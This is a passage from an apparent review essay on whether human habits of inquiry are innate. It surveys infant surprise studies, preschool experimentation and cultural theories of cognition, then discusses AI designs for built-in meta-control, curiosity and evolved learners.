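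The linguist Noam Chomsky took up Peirce's idea and called the innate capacity a science-forming faculty. Given a question and some evidence, it makes only a few theories intelligible to us. If those theories happen to overlap with the truth, we get a science; otherwise, we are left with what Chomsky calls a mystery. He found the appeal to evolution less convincing than Peirce did, because being good at physics didn't help our ancestors have more children, and he attributed the overlap to luck.

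Chomsky agrees that inquiry is innate, but he attributes it to a specialised mental faculty and never suggested that this faculty consists of a few simple habits. The faculty would also not be fully general. If he is right, there are domains in which no amount of surprise, experiment or attention to contradictions would help us, because we cannot form the right hypothesis.

A less demanding guessing instinct might be a preference for simple hypotheses. It is general and short to state, and Dessalles shows that it can be useful. Asked to complete "abc is to abd as ppqqrr is to …", most people answer ppqqss, which is also the answer that allows the shortest description of the whole pattern. But the length of a description depends on the language used. A missing eyebrow takes little to describe for a learner that already has a concept of eyebrows, but a great deal for one that has only pixels.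 Dessalles acknowledges the problem and recommends giving machines the human sense of simplicity wherever people have to understand their output. How much this would build in depends on how many concepts the human sense of simplicity relies on, and how many of those a newborn already has.

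## What human infants bring to learning, and what culture adds

Newborns cannot answer questions and can hardly reach for anything, so psychologists find out what infants expect mainly by timing how long they look at things. The results bear on the proposal for innate habits of inquiry because it is modeled on people. If children are born with knowledge about objects and people, or if they learn to inquire from the adults around them, then a machine with a few innate habits would not be following the human example.

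### Surprise in the first year

In a typical study, an infant watches a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall. The experimenter then lifts the screen to show the ball either in front of the wall or beyond it, as if it had passed through. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible outcome, a response psychologists call "violation of expectation".

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations). Visual novelty alone, such as a ball taking a new path to a sensible place, had an effect of about the same size, but the two effects varied separately. For example, infants who had grown thoroughly used to the display reacted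 more strongly to visual novelty but not to impossible events. This counts against the old objection that infants look longer at impossible events only because those events look different. The true effect may be smaller than 0.29, because one of two statistical checks suggested that some weak results had gone unpublished.

If each infant's two looking times are moderately correlated, a study needs about 95 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the pooled studies averaged 25. Failures to replicate should therefore be common even if the effect is real. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports that infants' pupils reacted no differently to four kinds of unexpected event, including violations of solidity, than to expected ones, but with only 21 infants this is weak evidence either way.

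Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, studied what infants do after a surprise besides look longer, testing 110 infants aged 11 months. In the first experiment, 40 infants saw an object either behave normally or do something impossible, such as pass through a wall. The experimenter then moved the object up and down while a hidden device squeaked. Later she moved it again, together with a new object, while the same squeak played. Infants who had seen the object do something impossible looked towards it when they heard the sound, which suggests that they had learned to connect the two. The other infants showed no sign of learning. The effect disappeared when the final sound was new, or when the experimenter taught the infants about a different object.

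In the last experiment, another 40 infants had a minute to play with the object they had just watched and with a new toy. Infants who had seen nothing odd explored both about equally, while those who had seen a violation preferred the object involved. They tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to hover in mid-air. Stahl and Feigenson interpreted this as a simple kind of hypothesis testing, since banging tests whether a thing is solid and dropping tests whether it falls.

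This is the most direct evidence that infants inquire, and it comes from four groups of ten infants. The result for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The infants may also have been trying to make the strange event happen again rather than investigating it. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests another explanation, that surprise makes infants' actions more varied, as it does in rats, and that they gradually come to favour the informative ones. This could explain why surprised infants do more of everything, but it doesn't easily explain why each group favoured the action that matched what it had seen.

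In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) repeated the basic result with 46 infants in the same laboratory. Over 30 seconds, infants who had seen an object appear to pass through a wall spent 3.8 seconds longer on it than on a new toy. For infants who had seen the wall stop the object, the difference was 0.1 seconds. Two more groups of 20 also saw the object appear to pass through the wall, but the experimenter then turned the wall round to show a large hole in it. These infants did not prefer the object.

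If the infants had only been excited, the hole should have made no difference, so the result suggests that they wanted an explanation and got one. The experiment is clever, but the evidence is weaker than two successful groups might imply, because the second result was only marginally significant and Perez and Feigenson compared both groups with the same 24 infants from the first experiment. If those 24 were unusually keen explorers, both comparisons would be misleading. However, the infants who looked longest at the hole also ignored the object most, and an unusual comparison group would not easily explain that.

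Independent support is limited. Perez and Feigenson could cite only a few published studies in which surprise made infants explore more. In one, other researchers, Sim and Xu, showed 13-month-olds an experimenter apparently drawing balls at random from boxes containing balls of many colours. The infants spent more time reaching into a box that had yielded balls of a single colour. Most of the other follow-ups come from Feigenson's group. For instance, Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, found that children aged three to six learned new words after surprising events but not after expected ones.

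The response to surprise seems to be general. In *Infants' Domain-General Responses to Expectancy Violations* (2026), 14- to 27-month-olds watched 16 events, some about objects and some about people. A single underlying tendency fitted their reactions better than separate tendencies for physical and social surprises, and it predicted how curious they were later. Infants also respond this way when the expectation is one they had to learn. According to Hespos and Baillargeon (2007), infants of five and a half months expect an object to fall if nothing is underneath it, but they don't consider how much of it is supported until about a month later. Yet when Stahl and Feigenson made a car hover, infants explored much as they did after the violation of solidity. The proposal requires a habit of this kind, which doesn't depend on where an expectation came from.

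Curiosity doesn't always help infants learn, however. In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues let 25 infants of about 21 months choose, by looking, which object on a screen they would hear named. Another 25 heard the names in an order chosen by an infant in the first group, and 25 more heard them in random order. All three groups remembered some of the words, but the infants who had chosen did no better than the others. The researchers had published their plan in advance and expected the opposite, so this result deserves more weight than most in the field. Choosing may matter more when infants have to discover the answer themselves than in word learning, where an adult supplies it.

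### Experiments by preschoolers

By the age of four, children do things that look more like experiments. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, showed 64 preschoolers a red box with two levers that could make a duck and a straw puppet pop up. With 16 of them, the experimenter and the child always pressed one lever each at the same time, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. The other 48, in three groups, also saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then put the red box next to a new yellow one and left the child to play for a minute.

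Children who had not found out how the red box worked played with it longer than with the new box. Two of the three other groups preferred the new box, and the third played equally with both. Of the 16 children who had not found out how the red box worked, 12 pressed each lever separately, which was enough to solve the puzzle. But this may not have been a deliberate test, because anyone who plays with two levers for long enough is likely to press each one alone.

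Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, designed a study to deal with that objection. They showed 60 preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when the right beads touched it. Twenty children saw all four sample beads work, and the other 40 saw only two work. Every child then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine. One pair was stuck together, and the other could be separated.

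Only 1 of the 20 children who thought that every bead worked separated the loose pair and tried each bead alone, since they had little left to find out. Among the children who thought that only some beads worked, 19 of 40 did so. Otherwise, the second group's play was no more varied than the first's. The 19 had, in effect, picked the action with the higher expected information gain.

In a second experiment, 40 more children had only the stuck pair. Of the 20 who had reason to wonder which bead was responsible, 9 tilted the pair on end and touched the machine with one bead and then the other. Only 1 of the other 20 did this. No adult had shown them the trick, and Cook and colleagues had not thought of it themselves until they saw some children do it in a pilot study.

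Some preschoolers can invent a test, which strongly suggests that experimenting does not come only from school. But more than half of the children who had something to discover didn't run the test, and all of them had spent about four years among adults who answer questions and show them how toys work. Many came from children's or science museums, whose visitors may be unusually inquisitive. Cook and colleagues do not claim that preschoolers understand experimental design, and they expected the ability to break down when there were more variables or children already had strong beliefs. They presumed that using it on problems of any complexity requires a scientific education.

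Research in schools supports their caution. David Klahr and Milena Nigam (2004) had eight- to ten-year-olds design experiments with balls and ramps. Of the children explicitly taught to change one thing at a time, 77% mastered the rule, compared with 23% of those who explored the same equipment on their own. Schools still teach the rule as a separate skill, and *The role of working memory for learning with context-personalized tasks* describes a recent trial of ways to teach it in six German elementary schools. *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning* concludes that noticing ambiguous evidence and choosing a test to resolve it develop independently, so they may be separate habits.

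*Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* (Bramley, Jones and colleagues, 2022) argues that changing several things at once can also be a better strategy than changing one at a time. Suppose one of eight switches turns on a lamp. A child who tries them one at a time may need seven attempts. A child who flips four together, then two of the four that could still be right, then one of the last two, will always find it in three. When few things matter, as is often the case, a child who breaks the schoolroom rule of changing one thing at a time may be inquiring well. A designer who built that rule into a machine would therefore be building in a strategy that is less general than it looks.

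Children's surroundings also seem to affect how they explore. In *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years*, Bass and Bonawitz (2024) pooled play data from 278 preschoolers and found that children from poorer neighbourhoods explored more variably. The study cannot show why, since it only correlated play with the income and education typical of each child's postcode.

### The case that people start with more

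Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants are born with several separate systems of core knowledge, including ones for objects, agents, number and space. On her view, a newborn doesn't have to discover that the world contains lasting, solid things. This core knowledge is narrow and changes little throughout life, and later learning builds on it.

*Early knowledge of object motion*, a study from Spelke's research group, tested this by comparing two principles. According to continuity, an object moves along one connected path and doesn't pass through other objects. According to inertia, a freely moving object doesn't suddenly change speed or direction. Spelke predicted that infants would grasp continuity better, while the rival theory, on which knowledge comes from acting on things, predicted that they would grasp inertia better. Infants respected continuity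 months before they showed much sensitivity to inertia. Some other knowledge about objects also comes later. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* reports that infants were sensitive to some of gravity's effects at seven months but not at five.

A four-month-old has had months to learn that things are solid, so some of the best evidence for core knowledge comes from animals whose experience researchers can control. Newly hatched chicks follow the first conspicuous object they see as if it were their mother. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) let chicks with no experience of hidden objects choose between two screens after the object they had been following disappeared. The chicks went to the screen big enough to hide it. If chicks can hatch with expectations like this, there is no general reason babies couldn't be born with them.

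Human toddlers are a problem for this account. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, dropped a toy behind a screen and let two-year-olds look for it. The children ignored whether a barrier was in its way, although much younger infants seem surprised when an object goes through one. Children of two and a half succeeded. Defenders of core knowledge usually reply that searching puts extra demands on memory and planning. They can also point to Hespos and Baillargeon, who found that infants' actions with objects in simpler tasks agree with where they look. Knowledge that cannot guide a search might still produce surprise, which is all a habit of inquiry would need at first.

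Psychologists also disagree about what looking times can show. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, defend the view that infants who respond differently to impossible events in well-controlled studies do hold the expectation being tested, though they say their review isn't neutral. Claims about infants' social knowledge have lately become harder to defend. A well-known 2007 study found that infants prefer a character who helps another to one who gets in the way, but ManyBabies, a large collaboration between laboratories, failed to reproduce this. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* notes that the new study used videos instead of live puppets, and that some other replications have succeeded.

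The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a position between inborn knowledge and general habits of inquiry. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he argues that the mind contains many innate learning mechanisms, each specialised for one kind of problem. Indigo buntings, for example, migrate at night and learn to find north as nestlings by watching which point the sky turns around. When the biologist Stephen Emlen raised some in a planetarium whose sky turned around Betelgeuse, they later navigated as if Betelgeuse were the pole star. They could not have inherited this information, so they must have learned it, but the mechanism they used is useless for learning anything else.

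If human learning works like this throughout, the list of innate mechanisms will be long. Carruthers also offers some support for the proposal, though. In *Basic Questions* (2018), he argues that curiosity is a primitive attitude in animals and infants, and that a creature can want to know where the food is without having a concept of knowledge. In an earlier essay on the roots of scientific reasoning, he draws on accounts of Kalahari hunters who form hypotheses about an animal from faint tracks, argue over them and check them against further signs. He concludes that the basic abilities behind science are innate and older than science. But trackers spend years learning their craft from other trackers, so they are also good evidence for what culture can do.

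Two well-known papers apply the case for inborn structure to machines. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus lists ten things he would consider building in, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, and a distinction between a kind of thing and an instance of it. Almost none of the ten is a habit of inquiry, so his list is mostly an alternative to the proposal. It does show how much a designer might feel obliged to add to a learner meant to start with only a few habits.

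*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) argues that machines should have "start-up software" for intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and should learn by building causal models. It claims that children have this software early, without insisting that it is innate. One of its arguments is that the Deep Q network had about 924 hours of practice at the Atari game Frostbite, whereas a human player had about two. People can also take on a new goal in the game immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score.

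The argument about practice has since weakened. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which had no built-in concept of an object, achieved a median score above the human benchmark across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. So learning quickly doesn't always require core knowledge. The point about new goals has held up better, since a network trained for one score can't automatically pursue another.

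### The case that people start with less

Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that genetic evolution made only small changes to our ancestors' minds. In her view, human babies are more sociable and tolerant than other apes, pay special attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful versions of learning and memory processes that other animals also have. Children build what she calls "gadgets", distinctively human ways of thinking such as imitation, language and understanding other minds, from these parts with help from the people around them.

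Her best example is reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a specialised reading system, so every reader must have acquired one by learning. Yet skilled readers recognise words quickly and without effort, and they use much the same area of the brain to do it. A skill that is fast, automatic and localised in the brain can therefore come from culture. This doesn't show that any other skill did, but it removes a common reason for thinking that such skills are innate.

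It is less clear whether infants are born able to imitate. For decades, textbooks said that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found no good evidence that they copied any of a range of gestures. Andrew Meltzoff, who first reported this copying, replied with colleagues that the tests were flawed and that the data did show infants copying tongue movements. Heyes thinks infants learn to imitate largely because adults imitate them. When a mother smiles back at her baby, she lets the baby connect the feeling of a smile with the sight of one.

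Evidence about understanding other minds comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after a school opened in the 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states and did poorly on tests of recognizing that someone else holds a false belief. They did better as they learned more of these signs. The groups were small, but the result is striking because most children pass the usual tests at around four or five.

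If inquiry is also a gadget, a four-year-old may have learned what looks like an innate habit from years of conversation. Heyes and colleagues make a related claim about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They argue that parents and teachers show children which inner signals should make them confident and which should make them doubt. Recognizing when one is unsure is a good part of what inquiry requires.

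This account also faces a regress, since a child has to learn the first gadgets without already having any. Heyes answers that general learning processes, biased attention and helpful adults are enough. Her theory works best for skills that vary from one culture to another. It explains the earliest evidence less well, because three-month-olds look longer at impossible events without being taught to, and the chicks had nobody to learn from.

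Buckner takes a middle position, defending a form of empiricism in which the mind has no innate knowledge but does have a few innate faculties that work on any subject matter, such as perception, memory, imagination, attention and social cognition. Memory, for example, lets a learner go back over a single important event, and imagination lets it try out an action before performing it. Buckner thinks engineers have already built rough versions of several of these faculties from neural networks, and that the next step is to make them work together.

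Buckner's account is the closest of the three to the proposal, because a faculty for going back over past events serves much the same purpose as a habit of replaying them. But the faculties are much larger than the habits. A designer still has to decide what to store in memory and how to direct attention, and can hide a lot of knowledge in those decisions. The chicks would also be hard to explain on a strict version of Buckner's view, though he grants animals some inborn biases.

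### Reasoning from premises

Under the proposal, a learner with the right habits could also work out how to reason analytically. The most famous evidence on whether people do this unaided comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. The state was collectivising farms and opening schools, so he could compare villagers who had never been to school with others who had recently had a little education.

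In one problem, Luria told people that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many villagers who couldn't read declined to answer. One said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that people in his village spoke only of what they had seen. Villagers who couldn't read did better with problems about familiar things, such as where cotton grows. People with even a year or two of schooling usually solved both kinds. Luria concluded that the ability to reason from the words of a problem alone develops with schooling and new forms of work.

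Luria's comparison had serious faults. The groups differed in age, occupation and involvement with the new collective farms as well as in education, and he published few statistics. The villagers also had reason to be careful about what they said to educated strangers during a violent political campaign. And declining to answer is different from being unable to reason, since someone who says he cannot know about bears he has never seen is applying a general rule to a particular case.

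Sylvia Scribner found the same kind of answer among unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia. She told one man that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. He replied that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith, but he didn't. His reply was itself logical, provided he meant that he could answer only if he knew Mr Smith. Scribner also found that villagers who did argue from the premises nearly always reached the right conclusion. The main thing the villagers lacked was the custom of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of argument.

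Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) gave unfamiliar premises to Brazilian adults who had never been to school. The adults reasoned from them much more readily when told that the premises were about another planet. Dias and Harris had earlier got similar results from young children by presenting false premises, such as that all cats bark, as make-believe. People seem able to draw conclusions from such premises without schooling, but schooling makes them treat doing so as normal.

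Luria couldn't separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy, but Scribner and Michael Cole could by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai invented their own script in the nineteenth century. They learn it from one another outside school and use it mainly for letters and records. Some Vai read Arabic for religious study, some learned English at school, and many didn't read at all. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared these groups on a wide range of tasks.

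Literacy had no general effect on thinking. People who read the Vai script were better at tasks that resembled using it, such as piecing together a sentence from separately spoken syllables. People who had studied the Koran did better on one kind of memory test. Only English schooling made a difference on syllogisms, and its clearest effect across the tasks was on how well people explained their answers.

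Critics, including the anthropologist Jack Goody, replied that the Vai use their script for letters and don't have libraries, textbooks or centuries of written argument, so their literacy is too limited to show what writing can do for a society. This is a fair objection to claims about civilisations, but not to Scribner and Cole's finding about individuals. However, the Vai weren't assigned to school at random, and people who have been to school are used to answering odd questions from someone who already knows the answer, which weakens Scribner and Cole's comparison.

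### Which habits look innate

Attending to surprise has the strongest case for being built in. Infants do it at three months, and Kunin and colleagues found that the effect was, if anything, larger in younger infants. Replaying experience may be at least as old. When rats sleep, the cells that mark places in a maze fire again in the same order as on an earlier run, and rats do this without being taught.

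Children intervene and seek explanations before they start school, but the evidence that these habits are innate is weaker. Feigenson's laboratory found both in 11-month-olds, who have had plenty of time to learn them. How often children ask "why" also depends partly on culture. Mary Gauvain and colleagues (2013) examined the speech of three- to five-year-olds in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. The children asked plenty of questions, but far fewer "why" questions than American children do. Perhaps they looked for explanations in other ways.

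Children probably start with an innate tendency to judge whom to learn from, since studies that Bazhydai and colleagues cite found it in the first year of life. But a child has to learn a rule such as "ask the doctor about illness and the farmer about soil" from their society, because it depends on how that society divides up its knowledge.

Noticing contradictions is probably just as innate when it is only a kind of surprise, but it also has a learned part. People who have never been to school can work out what follows from two statements with nothing to look at, but whether they do it for a stranger depends heavily on education. Controlled experiment as a general method seems to be taught, though many four-year-olds can manage a simple case by themselves.

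Infants can be surprised only if they already expect something, so researchers can't observe these habits in an infant who has no knowledge, usually about solid objects, or tell how far the habits would have taken the infant without it. Only in a machine could someone deliberately separate the habits from the knowledge.

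## How meta-behaviours could be built into a machine

A machine with innate habits of inquiry needs a part that controls when it watches, when it acts and what it learns from. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a design with a separate component for this. Like Byrnes, they object that AI systems stop learning once training ends. Even during training, engineers do much of the work of learning. They choose the data, decide which kind of training comes first, watch the error and step in when something goes wrong. The three researchers want the machine to do these jobs itself.

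### Learning by watching and learning by doing

Their design has two learning systems. System A learns from observation, as a baby does when she gets used to the sounds of her language months before she can speak it. It takes a piece of data x from some source D, such as a clip from a collection of videos, and a task generator G splits the clip into an input and a target:

(x_in, x_tar) = G(x).

The input might be the first half of the clip and the target the second half. System A is a network f with weights θ, and training looks for the weights with the smallest average error:

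θ* = arg min over θ of E[L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)],

where L is the error on one example and E is the average over D. Next-word prediction fits this formula too, with the next word as the target.

System A needs somebody to supply D and G, and nothing in the formula selects the clip most worth watching next. Because System A only watches, it also has trouble telling causes from correlations.

System B learns from action, as a child learns to walk. Its policy π picks an action a_t in each state s_t, and training tries to maximise

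J(π) = E[sum from t = 0 to T of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t)],

where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards, as in the Deep Q network. With γ at 0.9, music that starts two steps from now is worth 0.81 of what it would be worth immediately. System B can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-chosen r. A realistic body also has some 200 to 300 independent ways of moving. Even if each were simply on or off, 200 of them would allow about 10^60 combinations at every moment.

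Each system can help with the other's weakness. System A can give System B a compact description of the scene, a model for trying out actions in advance, and an intrinsic reward for going where predictions are poor. System B can turn the head or pick up an object, which gives System A better data. Some game-playing programs already combine the two, and in a way language models do too. But engineers decide when to switch between them, and in language models they typically make one main switch, from learning from text to learning from reward.

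Children switch between watching and acting all the time. To copy an adult opening a jar, a child has to watch, work out which movement of her own hands matches the adult's, try it, and watch again. Roboticists often avoid the matching step by having a person steer the robot's own arms, but this limits how many skills they can teach.

### System M and a new toy

System M, for "meta-control", does the switching. It receives a few summary signals, s^m, about how the machine is doing and responds with a control action, a^m, according to a policy π(a^m | s^m). A control action can open or close the path between two parts of the machine, put System A or B into learning mode, set an internal reward, or play back a memory. System M doesn't process images or move muscles itself.

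Dupoux and colleagues sort the signals into three kinds. Epistemic signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and novelty, concern the machine's own knowledge. Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for things like faces, direct gaze or an object looming towards the eyes. Somatic signals, such as pain, hunger and sleepiness, come from the body.

They use a toddler with a new toy to show how many ways a child can learn. She can explore the toy at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what it might do. The sequence below is an illustration put together from their list of signals and the effects they report for each.

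| What happens | Signal | What System M does |
|---|---|---|
| The child sees a toy unlike any she knows | Novelty, uncertainty | Directs her eyes and hands to it and turns on learning |
| She pushes a knob and a drawer pops open | Unexpected outcome | Speeds up learning and shifts to exploring |
| Her father catches her eye, raises his voice and points to a button | Teaching signals | Treats what he shows her as a general fact about such toys |
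| The button does nothing, and nor does the next one he suggests | Unreliable informant | Goes back to exploring |
| The drawer shuts on her finger | Pain | Drops the plan, pulls the hand back, then replays the event and learns from this one case |
| She falls asleep | Sleep | Shuts off the senses and muscles and replays memories to both systems |

Imagination uses the same parts. System M feeds Systems A and B from memory instead of the senses, sends their actions to an internal simulation instead of the muscles, and turns on learning when an imagined attempt works.

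Several of these responses closely match the candidate meta-behaviours. System M attends to surprise and contradiction, weighs informants and replays experience. But only five of the sixteen signals on the researchers' list, which they describe as incomplete, are epistemic. Six are species-specific, including detectors for self-propelled motion and for snakes, and these look more like core knowledge than habits of inquiry. The defence for including them is that they can be very simple. An infant's preference for faces, for example, amounts to a preference for a dark T-shape on a white background. So System M is a version of the innate-habits proposal, though not a minimal one. Its designers don't claim that it would lead the machine to a theory of knowledge or to analytic reasoning.

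They also propose that System M should be hardwired as a fixed table of when to explore, plan and act. They admit this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed System M can route a teacher's words to the learning systems, so the machine could still learn from instruction. That answer works for facts and skills, but less well for a rule such as "change one thing at a time", which itself governs when to act and what to observe. A pupil who has learned the rule must be storing it in System A or B, so those systems end up doing part of System M's job. If Heyes is right that children learn from adults which inner signals should make them doubt, a good deal of meta-control would be in Systems A and B.

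System M also depends on accurate signals. If System A is wrong but confident, System M receives no sign of uncertainty to trigger exploration.

### How much of it exists

Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and report neither building nor testing the whole of it, but they list parts that already work. In prioritised replay, for instance, a program relearns most often from the past experiences it predicted least accurately. Another program sets how long it simulates possible moves before making one.

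Another group has tested a small example, *Meta-Dyna*, an agent with a controller modelled on the brain's prefrontal cortex. *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents* describes its performance on a version of the game Pong in which both the goal and the reliability of actions changed during play. A Deep Q network adapted poorly, with an average reward below 0.4 in every condition. Meta-Dyna did better, but so did Dyna-Q, an older design that learns a model of its environment. At least part of Meta-Dyna's advantage over the Deep Q network therefore came from having such a model, rather than from its controller.

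Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing each system in the full design separately, then comparing the whole design with people. One could count the attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level in a language. They think fully autonomous learning across many domains is probably decades away.

### What LeCun would have the machine predict

LeCun has firm views about System A in particular. He is now executive chairman of a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and he sets out his case in an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). He gives three limits of language models:

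- They learn to predict every detail of their input. This works for text, where a network can give a probability to each word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video.
- They have no model of how an action changes the world, so they can't plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal.
- Developers patch the gaps by training on more questions and answers, but the supply of unusual questions never ends.

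LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next list from the current one. If a ball rolls past a tree, the lists can record the ball's position and leave out the fluttering of each leaf. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder outputs the same list, such as all zeros, for every frame. The next list is then easy to predict, but the encoder has learned nothing, so training must also reward it for keeping information.

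LeCun's account of curiosity fits the proposal for innate habits. A machine should predict how reliable its own predictions are, try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model when it is wrong. On its own, this rule could keep the machine watching television static, which never becomes predictable. JEPA might help, because an encoder that drops whatever it can't predict would drop the static too. LeCun's example of curiosity is an eight-month-old who keeps throwing toys off a high chair and watching them fall. He says most six-month-olds haven't yet worked out that objects fall. Hespos and Baillargeon found that infants understand this earlier for an object with nothing underneath it, so throwing may not be how they first learn it.

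The first of his three limits, which concerns video, is the most convincing. The second, the lack of search, applies to what he calls a "pure" language model. He grants that systems that generate many answers and pick the best use a primitive kind of search, though he would prefer to search among abstract representations instead of words. But current systems also learn by reinforcement to try a line of reasoning, drop it and start again, so this objection no longer clearly applies to them. The third limit is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, although he could reply that Astra is not a pure language model either.

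LeCun thinks "a few conceptual breakthroughs" still stand between present AI and the intelligence of people or even animals. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not expect language models to lead to human intelligence. He also rejects the phrase "general intelligence", because by the no-free-lunch theorem any learner can be efficient at only a small share of all possible tasks. This objection is only about the wording, since a system that could learn in very different domains would be general enough for the question here, even if it failed in most of the domains a mathematician could define.

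### Evolution as an outer loop

The three systems of the blueprint depend on one another, which makes them hard to start. System A needs the data that good actions provide, System B needs System A's description of the scene to act well, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals solve this problem by being born with all three partly working, so Dupoux and colleagues propose to evolve the machine's starting state.

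Let φ stand for a machine's genome. At birth, φ sets the starting weights of Systems A and B and the whole of System M:

A_0, B_0, M = Init(φ).

The inner loop is one lifetime. System M stays the same while A and B learn from their environment, Env:

A_(i+1), B_(i+1) = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env).

The outer loop plays the part of evolution. It scores the whole lifetime of K steps, with a lower score for a better life, and looks for a better genome:

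next φ = arg min over φ of L(A_0 … A_K, B_0 … B_K).

Researchers use the term bilevel optimisation for a method with two loops of learning. In the inner loop, each machine learns during its own lifetime. The outer loop adjusts System M, which controls the machine's habits of inquiry, over many generations, so each new machine starts with habits learned by earlier ones. People would write only the scoring rule and the environments. A designer who wrote the habits by hand would avoid running the outer loop but might choose the wrong ones.

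That cost is the main practical objection. A whole lifetime gives the outer loop a single data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of steps. At the very least, that is

10^6 lifetimes × 10^6 steps = 10^12 steps.

However, a million steps is far shorter than a human childhood. At ten steps a second and twelve waking hours a day, five years of childhood contain about 790 million steps. A million such childhoods contain 7.9 × 10^14.

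Computing may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight at each step. A network of a billion weights would therefore need about 4.7 × 10^24 operations for the million childhoods, roughly 15 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The largest companies could probably supply that much computing. But this estimate excludes the computing needed to simulate the world, and a network the size of a human brain would need far more weights.

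Time is the harder constraint, because each generation has to finish before the next one starts. At 10,000 steps a second, one childhood takes about 22 hours. A thousand generations would take two and a half years, even if all thousand children in each generation were simulated in parallel. Nobody knows whether a thousand generations would be anywhere near enough.

Dupoux and colleagues accept that this approach would take an enormous amount of computing. They want learners that need less data and computing within each lifetime, and an "evolutionary curriculum" that begins with simple, predictable environments and makes them more varied as the machines improve. They add that the method need not reproduce the full complexity of an animal, since it could also evolve simpler machines for simpler surroundings. These are sensible directions, but the researchers do not estimate how much each would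 save. Simulators are also a problem, because they must be realistic enough for machines to learn from and fast enough to run for millions of lifetimes.

### Searching for curiosity

Jeff Clune gives the general reason for accepting such a drawback in *AI-GAs*. He describes the usual approach to AI research as a two-phase plan in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then somebody puts them together. His partial list has dozens of blocks, including several that resemble meta-behaviours, such as exploration from intrinsic motivation, active learning and causal reasoning. The successful combinations he knows of use about six to thirteen blocks. Thirteen blocks form 78 pairs whose members might interfere with each other, and fifty form 1,225, so combining the blocks could be much harder than discovering them.

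Clune would have a search process find these blocks, along with the environments to learn in. He says this is the only approach that is certain to work, because evolution has already produced human minds. But evolution's success shows only that the approach worked with evolution's resources, and Clune calls the computation involved "unfathomable". It is still unclear how much of that computation a better-designed search could skip.

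One search for a meta-behaviour took surprisingly little computation. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for programs that would make a reinforcement learner curious. Each program receives the learner's latest experience and returns an intrinsic reward. The researchers wrote a small programming language with components such as neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance, and limited each program to seven operations. After they removed duplicates and programs that could not work, about 52,000 were left.

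The search tested programs in a simulated room, where a program scored well if the learner visited many different squares. To save time, it stopped testing programs that did badly early on and used the results so far to predict which ones to try next. It tried 26,000 programs in the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor. About one in 200 was clearly better than the rest.

The winning algorithm used only five operations. A small network learns to guess, from the latest view, which action the learner has just taken. The reward is the difference between the network's guess for the new view and its guess for the previous one, so the learner gets the most reward when it moves between places where it tends to act differently. As far as Alet and colleagues knew, nobody had proposed this before, and they suspected that was because it looked too simple to work.

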